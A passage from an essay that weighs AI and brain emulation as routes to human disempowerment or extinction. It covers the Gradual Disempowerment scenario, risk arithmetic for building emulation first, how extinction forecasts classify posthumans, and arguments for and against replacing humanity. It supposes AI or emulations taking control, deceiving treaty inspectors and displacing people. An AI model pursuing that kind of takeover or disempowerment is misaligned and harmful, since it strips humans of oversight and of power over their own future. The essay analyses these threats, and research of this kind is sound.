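Cohen and Hutter also limit their argument to models that developers train to be as human-like as possible. They think systems trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning are much more dangerous. If a developer starts with an imitator and then rewards it for results, the argument no longer applies, even if the model still sounds exactly like the person it was trained to imitate.

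### Losing control without a coup

Competition could displace humans whether the new workers were emulations or synthetic AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this might happen with AI. In its scenario, AI improves step by step, companies and governments adopt it because it works better than people do, and humans eventually lose influence over their own future, even if no AI plots against them.

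Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people at present. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems don't work without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without people. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. An economy that neglected its people would therefore lose most of its workers and customers.

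Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue. Such states don't depend much on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do. Similarly, an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them, but one that spread among AIs could survive even if it was fatal to humans.

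They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little power in the states around them. In this outcome, people may become richer but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. They might be priced out of land and energy, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive.

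If emulations did the displacing, each of these safeguards would change in a different way.

| System | What protects people now | If synthetic AI takes over the work | If emulations take over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | It needs human workers and customers | Much of its output may be of no use to humans | Workers start with human tastes but spend most of their pay on hardware |
| State | It needs human taxpayers and soldiers | Soldiers may never refuse an order | Soldiers can refuse, unless someone has selected them for obedience |
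| Culture | Ideas need living human hosts | Ideas can spread even if they kill humans | Ideas spread through minds that began as human but don't need food |

Biological humans could fare equally badly in the last two columns. Even if every emulated soldier had a conscience, an emulated landlord could still evict a farmer to build a data centre. Someone who counts emulations as part of humanity would see a large difference between the two columns, because in the last one minds with human motives still run the world. That difference might not last, since competition could remove leisure, and perhaps consciousness, from the emulations too.

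Kulveit and colleagues also identify a weakness in Hanson's idea of taxing uploads to support people who can't compete with them. Even a low tax could make everyone rich, but people who lived on it would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Officials could then cut the payments and lose little by doing so. Owning shares may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite its strong position at the start of the industrial revolution. But losing power didn't make the aristocrats extinct, so the example is much better evidence for displacement than for replacement.

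Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. Jedlička argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. The upheaval could therefore begin before the technology arrives.

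This seems right, and it applies to emulation too. A convincing video of an emulated mouse might set off strikes, bans and attacks on laboratories long before any emulation could do a human job. But Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They give reasons why opposition might fail, though they don't show that it must. They argue that companies which profit from replacing workers will use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and they discuss how a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress protests.

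### How each technology could bring the other

The risks from emulation and synthetic AI have related causes, because research on either technology could speed up the other.

Work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI. The Conversation's essay says this would probably happen before researchers achieved even a crude emulation. An emulation has to get nearly everything right, including memory, learning and emotion. An AI developer might need only one useful mechanism, such as the rule by which the brain learns from a few examples, and could ignore the parts that make people care about each other. An unfinished emulation project might therefore be worse than none, because it could produce AI with some of the brain's abilities but without its motives. 80,000 Hours reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other forms of AI.

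Experts have disagreed about how large this effect would be. At the 2019 workshop, Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, said that brain research might reveal insights that superintelligent AI depends on and nobody would otherwise have found. According to Wiley, Koene and Sandberg concluded that this might not happen, since researchers might emulate a brain without understanding its algorithms.

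How much emulation research helps AI developers probably depends on the kind of research. Better microscopes and software for tracing neurons help mainly with copying the brain. Discovering how neurons change as they learn is much more useful for AI, and it is also one of the main things emulation still lacks. Sandberg's argument is therefore weakest for much of the work that remains. But AI has advanced rapidly without copying the brain, so its developers might gain little from a discovery in neuroscience. A project could reduce the danger by publishing wiring maps and keeping its learning rules secret, but it would need those rules to finish an emulation, and its staff could take them to an AI company.

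AI can help emulation more directly. It has already made tracing neurons much faster, and in the January conversation Sandberg said emulation would become more feasible as AI drives down the cost of data centres. A well-behaved superintelligence might solve the remaining problems in a few years. People who fear being replaced by posthumans would then face that risk because AI had gone well. A badly behaved superintelligence might build emulations for its own purposes, such as gaining a large supply of human workers or predicting its opponents' actions.

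### The case for emulation first

If superhuman minds are coming anyway, it might be better for the first ones to be emulated humans. They would begin with familiar motives, and they could use their speed and numbers to work on AI alignment before anyone built a superhuman synthetic AI. But somebody would probably build one eventually, and humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and one to AI.

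*Superintelligence 27* lists some reasons why the second transition might go better after the first:

- New AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had large numbers of fast minds.
- Controlling an AI is probably easier for minds that are closer to it in ability.
- The group that developed emulation first might have a long enough lead to build AI without rivals rushing it.

A long lead has benefits, but it also puts the group that holds it in a good position to take over the world.

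Bostrom was also unsure that emulation would arrive gradually. A slow transition gives people more time to respond but makes it more likely that several powerful groups will emerge and compete. On balance, he thought starting with emulation probably reduces the risk in the first transition, while its effect on total risk is unclear.

An invented example shows what the total depends on. Let e be the risk of catastrophe from emulation and a the risk from AI that arrives afterwards. The world faces the second risk only if it survives the first, so the total is

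e + (1 − e) × a

Suppose emulation carries a 5% risk and AI would carry a 20% risk if it came without emulation. Emulation first is safer only if

0.05 + 0.95 × a < 0.20

which means that a has to be below 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8%. The emulations would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth just to make up for the danger they brought with them. If they cut it to 10%, the total would be 14.5%, which is a real improvement. If they cut it only to 18%, the total would rise to 22.1%.

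The required cut varies a great deal with the starting numbers.

| Risk from AI without emulation | Risk from emulation | Later AI risk must be below | Required cut in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 47.4% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 89.5% | 0.6% |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should therefore be attracted to building emulation first even if it helps only slightly, while someone who thinks AI is fairly safe should want strong evidence before adding another danger. This explains a lot of the disagreement, since two people could agree about everything to do with emulation and still disagree about whether to build it first. Yudkowsky's view of AI risk puts him near the bottom of the table or beyond it, while the Human+ AI Project complains that his position treats speculation as prediction.

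The formula leaves out some things that favour emulation. It assumes that emulation is harmless if AI comes first. If emulation still carried a 1% risk after the world had survived AI, the total risk with AI first would be 20.8%, and the limit on later AI risk would rise from 15.8% to about 16.6%. The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Emulations seem more likely to seize power than to kill everyone, so a person who thinks extinction is far worse than tyranny might accept a higher total risk in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

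### What AI progress has changed

These comparisons assume that someone can choose whether emulation or AI comes first. AI progress up to late 2026 has made this much less realistic, because AI is improving very fast while the most advanced complete wiring map of an adult brain is still that of a fly. In an older survey described in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence picked emulation as one of the approaches most likely to contribute to human-level machine intelligence, but no respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. Developments since then have mostly been consistent with the second group's answers.

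AI could help emulation catch up only while it is good enough to solve the hard problems in neuroscience but not yet good enough to be dangerous by itself. That period may be short or may not exist, since an AI that can work out how the human brain learns can probably also help design better AI. Some of the work is also slow however capable the AI is, because researchers have to run experiments on living animals, build thousands of microscopes and wait for them to scan.

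Because emulation is unlikely to arrive before superhuman AI, the danger that emulation research will speed up AI matters more. Suppose a large emulation programme has a 2% chance of finishing before superhuman AI arrives, and finishing first would cut the total risk from 20% to 14.5%. The programme's expected benefit is then 2% of 5.5 percentage points, or 0.11 points. In the other 98% of cases, AI arrives first, and the programme may have helped AI developers. If that help raised the AI risk from 20% to just over 20.1%, it would cancel the whole benefit. If the programme had a 30% chance of finishing first, the AI risk could rise to about 22.4% before the programme did more harm than good.

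80,000 Hours reaches a similar view without doing the calculation. It thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable for people who are pessimistic about other AI, if that work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. Making that happen now looks very hard unless something slows AI down.

*AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), the invitation to the January event, describes Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt to AI development. A long halt would give emulation or other kinds of enhancement time to arrive, and his hundred paranoid uploads make much more sense as a plan for that period than as a competitor to today's AI companies. Max More replied at the event that delay would also do harm, because everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AI might cure. He also warned that enforcing a halt would take an authoritarian world government, which could be an existential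 threat too. Sandberg took a position between them and thought that many layers of imperfect safeguards might make AI safe enough.

Some people would rather merge with AI than wait for emulation. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of the same conversation by a supporter of rapid AI development, says that Yudkowsky was sceptical of merging our brains with AI or using it to enhance our thinking. This seems to conflict with the hope for enhancement that Stellar Moments reports. He most likely objects to the AI rather than the enhancement, since an upload improved by other uploads would contain no synthetic mind with unknown goals.

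Tallinn's doubts in 2019 were more basic. He questioned whether emulation was a practical way to keep up with AI, and compared it to trying to help horses compete with cars. The comparison applies mainly if advanced AI already exists. Under a halt on AI development, emulations would not have to compete with such AI.

A halt would also make it important to tell emulations from synthetic AI. Emulations need large data centres too, so a treaty that shut down every large data centre would stop both. A treaty that made an exception for emulations would need inspectors who could recognise them. The inspectors would have to ask for the brain scan and test whether the running program came from it, because they couldn't rely on the hardware and a good imitator might pass any interview. An AI company with a neuromorphic model and a few real brain scans would have a strong incentive to claim that the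 model was somebody's emulation.

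## How forecasts count successors

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about human extinction must decide, as treaty inspectors would, which beings count as human and which as AI, but must do so before anyone has met them. Hardly anyone has published a probability of extinction through posthumans. The resolution criteria of existing forecasts, the written rules that decide which outcome counts as "yes", help show how much of that risk the forecasts include.

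### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most useful case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who summarised its questions on humanity's long-run future, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and wrote up the best case for their team's median answer and for higher and lower ones.

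Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward forecasters for accuracy. For questions that run past 2030, the institute used "reciprocal scoring", according to Hadshar's companion summary on AI risk. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted best got the highest scores. A participant with an unusual but well-founded fear of emulations would therefore have received no extra credit for it.

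According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce a consensus, but they didn't, and few people changed their minds.

### Who counts as human

Two of the questions asked when humans would go extinct and how many would be born from 2023 onwards. For these, Williams reports, a human was a biological creature that met any one of three conditions:

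- A chain of live births connects it to humans who were alive in 2022.
- It could mate with 2022 humans and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*.

The five test cases from earlier come out as follows.

| Case | Extinction under this definition? | Could it happen by 2100? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Upload | Yes | Possibly |
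| Emulation Massacre | Yes | Possibly |
| Outbreeding | No | No, it takes thousands of years |
| Descendant Massacre | No | Possibly |
| Part by Part | Yes, at no clear date | No, it takes centuries |

These are the same verdicts that Sauchelli's definition gave. Humans survive Descendant Massacre because the murderers had mothers.

The live-birth condition has other odd results. Suppose the engineered people grew in artificial wombs, could not breed with 2022 humans and looked nothing like *Homo* to a biologist. If their arrival is not considered a live birth, the same massacre by people with the same genes counts as human extinction. Neanderthals brought back by a laboratory, meanwhile, would probably pass all three tests and so count as human.

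Emulations also add nothing to the count of future births, however many copies there are. The median superforecaster expected extinction in the year 15,000 and another 500 billion births, while the median expert expected extinction in 6261 and another 135 billion births. Williams notes that both birth figures are only a third to a quarter of what today's birth rate would produce by the predicted extinction date. A switch from biological people to emulations would produce this shortfall, but so would ordinary low fertility, and we can't tell from the numbers which the forecasters had in mind.

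Some participants estimated future births with the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. That gives a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of all people who will ever be born. If about 110 billion people have been born so far, the total should then stay below 20 times that, or 2.2 trillion. Many philosophers reject the argument. Even if it works, it implies only that births of people like us will stop. If emulations don't count as people like us, Universal Upload would end those births as completely as an asteroid that killed everyone.

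### Extinction by 2100

It's less clear whether the same definition applied to the XPT's best-known numbers, the probabilities of extinction by 2100. Hadshar describes extinction as a human population below 5,000, without the three conditions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study of how to write questions about AI risk, does the same. A participant who thought of emulations as people could reasonably have counted Universal Upload as survival.

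One XPT team pointed out that about ten thousand people are believed to live in uncontacted tribes. That is twice the 5,000 survivors needed to prevent "extinction", so the realistic version of Universal Upload, in which everyone except these tribes uploads, would not count as extinction even under the strict biological definition.

The XPT also asked about catastrophes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, says it split existential catastrophe into extinction and the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Descendant Massacre would easily meet the second test. Universal Upload is harder to classify, because the test depends on the number of deaths, and animalists and their opponents disagree about whether anybody dies when they upload. The extinction question doesn't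 raise this problem, because it depends on who is left.

Neither question covers displacement. If emulations took over every government and bank while eight billion humans lived on in comfort, both would resolve "no".

### When AI gets the blame

XPT forecasters also estimated the chance of extinction caused by AI. According to McCaslin and colleagues, AI had to be the direct or proximate cause. This included events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the year before.

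That rule is sensible for a rogue AI, but it gives odd results in posthuman cases. Suppose an AI works out how to emulate brains in 2060, and twenty years later the emulations kill everyone without its help. This would not count as extinction by AI, because the AI's part came too early. It might still count if an emulation is itself an AI, which the rule as described leaves open. If a genetically enhanced dictator killed everyone with AI-guided weapons, that probably would count, even though the AI was following instructions.

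By late in the century, AI may be substantially involved in almost every large project. Under the test, nearly every extinction could then be attributed to AI, even if enhanced humans or emulations planned it. The AI figures may therefore already include some posthuman risk.

### What the named causes leave over

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Among experts the medians were 6% and 3%. The XPT also asked about other causes, so one could subtract the sum of the medians for each cause from the total to see whether the remainder might include extinction through posthumans, though the result may mislead. The subtraction below uses the medians that Hadshar gives for superforecasters.

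| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | No figure | No figure | 0.012% |
| Sum of the above | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Left over | 0.0085% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
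| Left over, as a share of the total | 85% | 86% | 53% |

More than half of the risk by 2100 seems to come from something nobody named. For experts, AI and nuclear war leave 6 − 3 − 0.55 = 2.45 percentage points, before subtracting anything for pathogens. (The 0.55% for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.)

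Neither remainder should be read as an estimate of posthuman risk, as the first column shows. The unexplained share by 2030 is 85%, and surely no superforecaster thought in 2022 that posthumans were the most likely cause of human extinction within eight years. Pathogens could explain only a little of that share. If posthumans explained the rest, we would expect the unexplained share to be highest in 2100, when they are least implausible, but it is lowest then.

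Most of the trouble is that medians don't add up. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a single cause:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Tom | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Wei | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The whole 3% is left over, although all three have accounted for every bit of their own total.

The remainder can be negative. If one forecaster gives 3% to AI alone, another gives 3% to nuclear war alone and a third gives 3% to each, the median for each cause is 3%, and the two medians add up to 6%. But the forecasters' totals are 3%, 3% and about 6%, so the median total is 3% and the remainder is minus 3 percentage points.

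The figures also come from different groups. The 3% for AI comes from 29 AI experts, while the 6% total comes from experts in several fields. The pathogen figures come from a survey outside the main tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers were worried about spreading dangerous information. Even if the gap is real, many things besides posthumans could account for it, such as nanotechnology, or a nuclear war followed by a plague when neither alone would have caused extinction. Part of the gap may also exist just because forecasters are comfortable writing down 1%.

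Other kinds of average don't automatically fix this. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of individual XPT forecasts, finds that with geometric means the annual risk from AI is about 40% of the total. A geometric mean becomes zero if a single forecast is zero, so the analysis leaves out the zeros, which were between 3% and 6% of the answers and mostly came from superforecasters. Ordinary means do add up if every participant answered every question consistently. It would be better to calculate each person's remainder first and then summarise the remainders, though the result would still only measure "everything else".

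### What the teams wrote about posthumans

One line in Williams is the closest the published summaries come to this subject. Participants forecasting the size and length of humanity's future disagreed about, among other things, "whether technological change would see post-human beings emerge". The summary gives no probability that such beings will emerge, and doesn't describe anyone who expected them to kill people.

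In their rationales on AI, the teams in Hadshar mention nanobots, engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as ways an AI might cause a catastrophe. They don't include emulations or enhanced humans among these. One team mentions mapping human mental processes, but only because some of its members thought AI couldn't advance far without it.

Several of the arguments also apply to posthumans. Teams that gave low numbers stressed how hard it would be to find and kill people in remote places, and how little reason an AI would have to try. One team compared these people to raccoons, which also pose no threat to an AI. This reasoning would apply about equally well to a government of emulations. It doesn't apply to voluntary replacement, where nobody has to be found and killed, although a tribe that has never heard of uploading couldn't choose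 it.

McCaslin and colleagues provide one indirect measure of how much forecasters care about emulation. They asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to various questions would tell them about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. On average, a popular question about brain emulation from a forecasting platform would resolve 0.23% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.14% for a question about machines matching human intelligence. The most informative question in the study, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths that met an ineffectual response, would resolve 6.34%. With only eight people, I wouldn't read much into the order of the small numbers, but the forecasters didn't treat emulation as irrelevant.

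### Ord, Oxford and Metaculus

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the nearest thing to a published number for the leftover category, because he gave it one directly. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He then added one in 30 for unforeseen risks of human making and one in 50 for other risks of human making. If the last two are independent, together they come to

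1 − (29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 5.3%

Posthumans could fall under either category, but so could much else, and a hostile emulation might instead count as unaligned AI. Ord's estimate also covers a different outcome from the XPT's. Under his broad definition of humanity, a happy Universal Upload is probably not a catastrophe, but permanent tyranny under an enhanced elite is one even if nobody dies. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* warns that some studies estimate the chance of extinction and others the chance of something less severe.

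At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 19%. By cause, the medians were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, and less than 0.6% for the other listed causes combined. Subtracting these from 19% leaves about 2.4 points. This remainder is no better an estimate of posthuman risk than the XPT's, because it also comes from subtracting medians.

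Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has several relevant questions, including *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In October 2025, the community forecast was 1%, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Forecasters have little reward for predicting an ordinary extinction, because none of them would be alive to receive the points. Posthuman extinction is the exception, because after Universal Upload, emulations of the forecasters could apply the resolution criteria, agree that humans were extinct and receive the points.

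A separate Metaculus series covers causes individually and includes a row for "other risks". *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the chance of near-extinction by 2100 as 0.13% for that row and 3.39% for AI, as of September 24, 2023. Near-extinction here means that the population falls by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25. Uploading would probably qualify if it spread worldwide within a decade, but not if it replaced humans gradually, with each generation uploading in old age.

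Forecasters gave the 0.13% specifically for unnamed causes, so it is a more direct estimate than any remainder. It is about a quarter of the XPT's remainder of 0.53 percentage points, but it is not an upper bound on posthuman risk, because forecasters may have counted emulations under AI.

| Source | Outcome | Total | From AI | Unnamed causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.53 points left over |
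| XPT experts, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 2.45 points left over, including pathogens |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | About 5.3%, estimated directly |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2.4 points left over |
| Metaculus series, 2023 | Near-extinction by 2100 | No figure | 3.39% | 0.13%, estimated directly |

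In December 2024, the 429 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* together gave emulation a 1.5% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If emulations that arrived first had a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is a made-up and rather high number, scenarios that need emulation to come first would add 0.15 percentage points to the total risk of extinction. The forecast doesn't cover emulations that arrive after AI, which is now the more likely order.

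### An attempt to forecast displacement

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years the human population stays below one million, or world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year. An emulation economy would have an enormous GDP, so if it kept two million humans on a reserve forever, the outcome would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

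The study's participants also estimated when they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

A reader asked whether this included humans who gradually enhance themselves into artificial intelligences, or who choose AI successors. The institute admitted that the question was ambiguous about merging with AI and allowed for displacement that people had chosen. In a footnote, the same reader counted chosen successors as human even if they were emulated minds. So two people who expected the same events could give dates centuries apart. I doubt this explains much of the 405-year gap, because the groups disagreed about many other things, but I can't rule it out from the answers alone.

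### How the forecasts have aged

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
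| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI risk figures from 2022 look out of date. After the tournament, participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the estimate from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Given how far AI has come since, most of them would presumably now give estimates much closer to the higher figures even without being told to assume it.

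The implications for posthumans are less clear, because the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The software for emulating a brain may also arrive earlier than forecast, but the microscopes and animal experiments seem more like carbon capture, which progressed more slowly than forecast.

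The results also don't show whose long-run forecasts are more reliable. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters scored almost the same overall, and the institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but that rule can't help predict something that has never happened.

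The experts weren't a random sample either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in existential risk. Experts who had read Bostrom were probably more likely than most people to have thought about uploads. Even so, they wrote little about posthumans in the summaries, most likely because nobody asked them about the subject.

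### Asking about outcome, cause and agent separately

A question like "Will AI cause human extinction?" combines who is left, how everyone else disappeared and who was responsible. It would be better to ask about them separately. When McCaslin and colleagues turned interviews into forecasting questions, they checked for cases where a draft would resolve "yes" or "no" wrongly, and tried not to make the wording too much work for forecasters. With those aims in mind, four short questions could do most of the job:

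1. *Outcome.* On December 31, 2100, will there be fewer than 5,000 living members of *Homo sapiens*? Software doesn't count. Engineered people count if they could have fertile children with people born before 2022.
2. *Survivors.* If so, which of these will exist: engineered descendants of humans, emulations, other artificial people, synthetic AI, or none of them?
3. *Cause.* Did most of the last humans die because somebody killed them, die naturally and leave too few children, undergo a procedure they expected to survive in another form, or disappear in some other way?
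4. *Agent.* Whose decisions made the difference: ordinary humans, enhanced humans, emulations, synthetic AI, or nobody's? Name every group that applies.

An emulation would be any program whose starting state came from a scan of a particular brain, even if someone changed it later. An AI that only carried out somebody else's plan would count as a tool, not an agent. Without the date in the first question, the slow cases can finish, and all five test cases get different answers.

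| Case | Survivors | Cause | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Upload | Emulations | A procedure they expected to survive | Ordinary humans |
| Emulation Massacre | Emulations | Killing | Emulations |
| Outbreeding | Engineered descendants | Too few children | Nobody |
| Descendant Massacre | Engineered descendants | Killing | Enhanced humans |
| Part by Part | Other artificial people | A procedure they expected to survive | Ordinary humans |

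The third question uses the phrase "expected to survive" so that forecasts can be scored without resolving philosophical disputes about personal identity. The fourth covers the case where an AI persuades everyone to upload, because forecasters could name both the AI and the people it persuaded. It also has no one-year limit, so an AI that deliberately arranged a massacre twenty years in advance would still count.

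In a Metaculus question that appears beside AdamK's *Date of birth of last human being*, forecasters predict how many "biological humans" will be alive at the end of 2300. The word "biological" excludes emulations but leaves open whether engineered descendants count.

Forecasters should answer the last three questions assuming that the answer to the first is "yes". Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and then divides 100 points between the possible sets of agents. If emulations acting alone get 4 points and enhanced humans acting alone get 2, the forecaster's estimates are 0.04% and 0.02%, and the estimates for all the sets must add up to 1%. Medians across forecasters still wouldn't add up this way, so the organisers should publish means or every forecaster's full answers.

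This also avoids asking people directly for very small probabilities, which they seem to be bad at giving. Readers of the XPT announcement singled out a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it mattered less for the tournament's participants. Dividing 100 points is much more familiar than choosing between one in ten thousand and one in ten million, although the chance of extinction itself would still be a small number.

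Displacement needs a separate question because it can happen while everyone is still alive. The reader who criticised the institute's wording suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to, and the institute thought that was a helpful direction. Respondents could answer this question separately for synthetic AI, emulations and enhanced humans, and those who expect all three to share power could say yes to each.

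Question writers should also settle the definitions before the first emulation exists, because by 2100 the judges might be emulations themselves and may have strong views on whether emulations count as human.

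## Whether replacement by successors would be a loss

Whether emulations will replace biological humans is a separate question from whether that would be bad. Some philosophers think it could be good. In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argued that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

### The case for replacement

The basic argument is short:

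1. What matters is that there are good lives and achievements, not which species they belong to.
2. Successors could have lives and achievements at least as good as ours.
3. So a world in which successors have replaced humans need not be worse than one in which humans continue.

Shiller supports step 1 by extending a principle of the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who thinks parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. If Savulescu is right, Shiller sees no reason it should matter whether the child runs on silicon.

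For step 2, Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that leaving out human faults, such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out, will be comparatively easy.

These arguments show at most that replacement would be no loss. To conclude that we should bring it about, Shiller adds his Future Beneficence Principle. According to this principle, if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations while giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if this changes which individuals will exist. Resources are limited, and the land and energy that keep one human alive might support many successors with better lives. By the figures in Hanson's 1994 essay, the energy in eight billion people's food could run about 13 trillion emulations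 at human speed.

The part about different individuals needs defence. A climate policy changes where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. A better policy would not have helped the people born on a ruined planet in 2200, because they would never have existed under it. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the planet for a small gain. Shiller argues that we must therefore have a duty to avoid choosing a worse-off population, and that it is hard to see why we would have that duty but no reason to choose a better-off one.

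One possible reason is that avoiding harm usually requires less sacrifice. For example, a generation can burn less coal and still have grandchildren. Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and for a couple who badly want a human grandchild it isn't. He answers that the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company, so they need not feel lonely or desperate.

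The argument also applies better to designed minds than to emulations. Faithful emulations keep their originals' faults, so anyone who wants to replace humanity with them would have to justify it by their longer lives, freedom from disease and lower need for resources.

Other philosophers want to create successors without wanting humans to disappear. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but that if a worsening climate or incurable viruses were slowly killing us off, we should build successors to carry on what was best in us.

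### Whether emulations would be conscious

If emulations feel nothing, a world of them contains no good lives, however active they are. The philosopher John Searle thought that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating symbols and gives excellent answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of it.

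Searle also considered a case much closer to emulation, in which the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes to copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought that there was still no understanding anywhere in the system, because the pipes reproduce only the pattern of activity and lack whatever about brains causes minds. He compared this to a computer model of digestion, which can't digest a pizza. The usual reply is that the system as a whole might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, since no single neuron in the speaker's brain understands it either.

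David Chalmers, who thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious, gave a different kind of argument in the 1990s. Suppose a surgeon gradually replaces a woman's neurons, as in the earlier thought experiment, and she ends up with no experience at all. Either her experience vanished with one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or it faded. If it faded, then halfway through she would have seen a bright red apple as dull pink while sincerely insisting that it was bright red. She would have been rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about her own mind. Chalmers found this much less plausible than the idea that her experience never changed.

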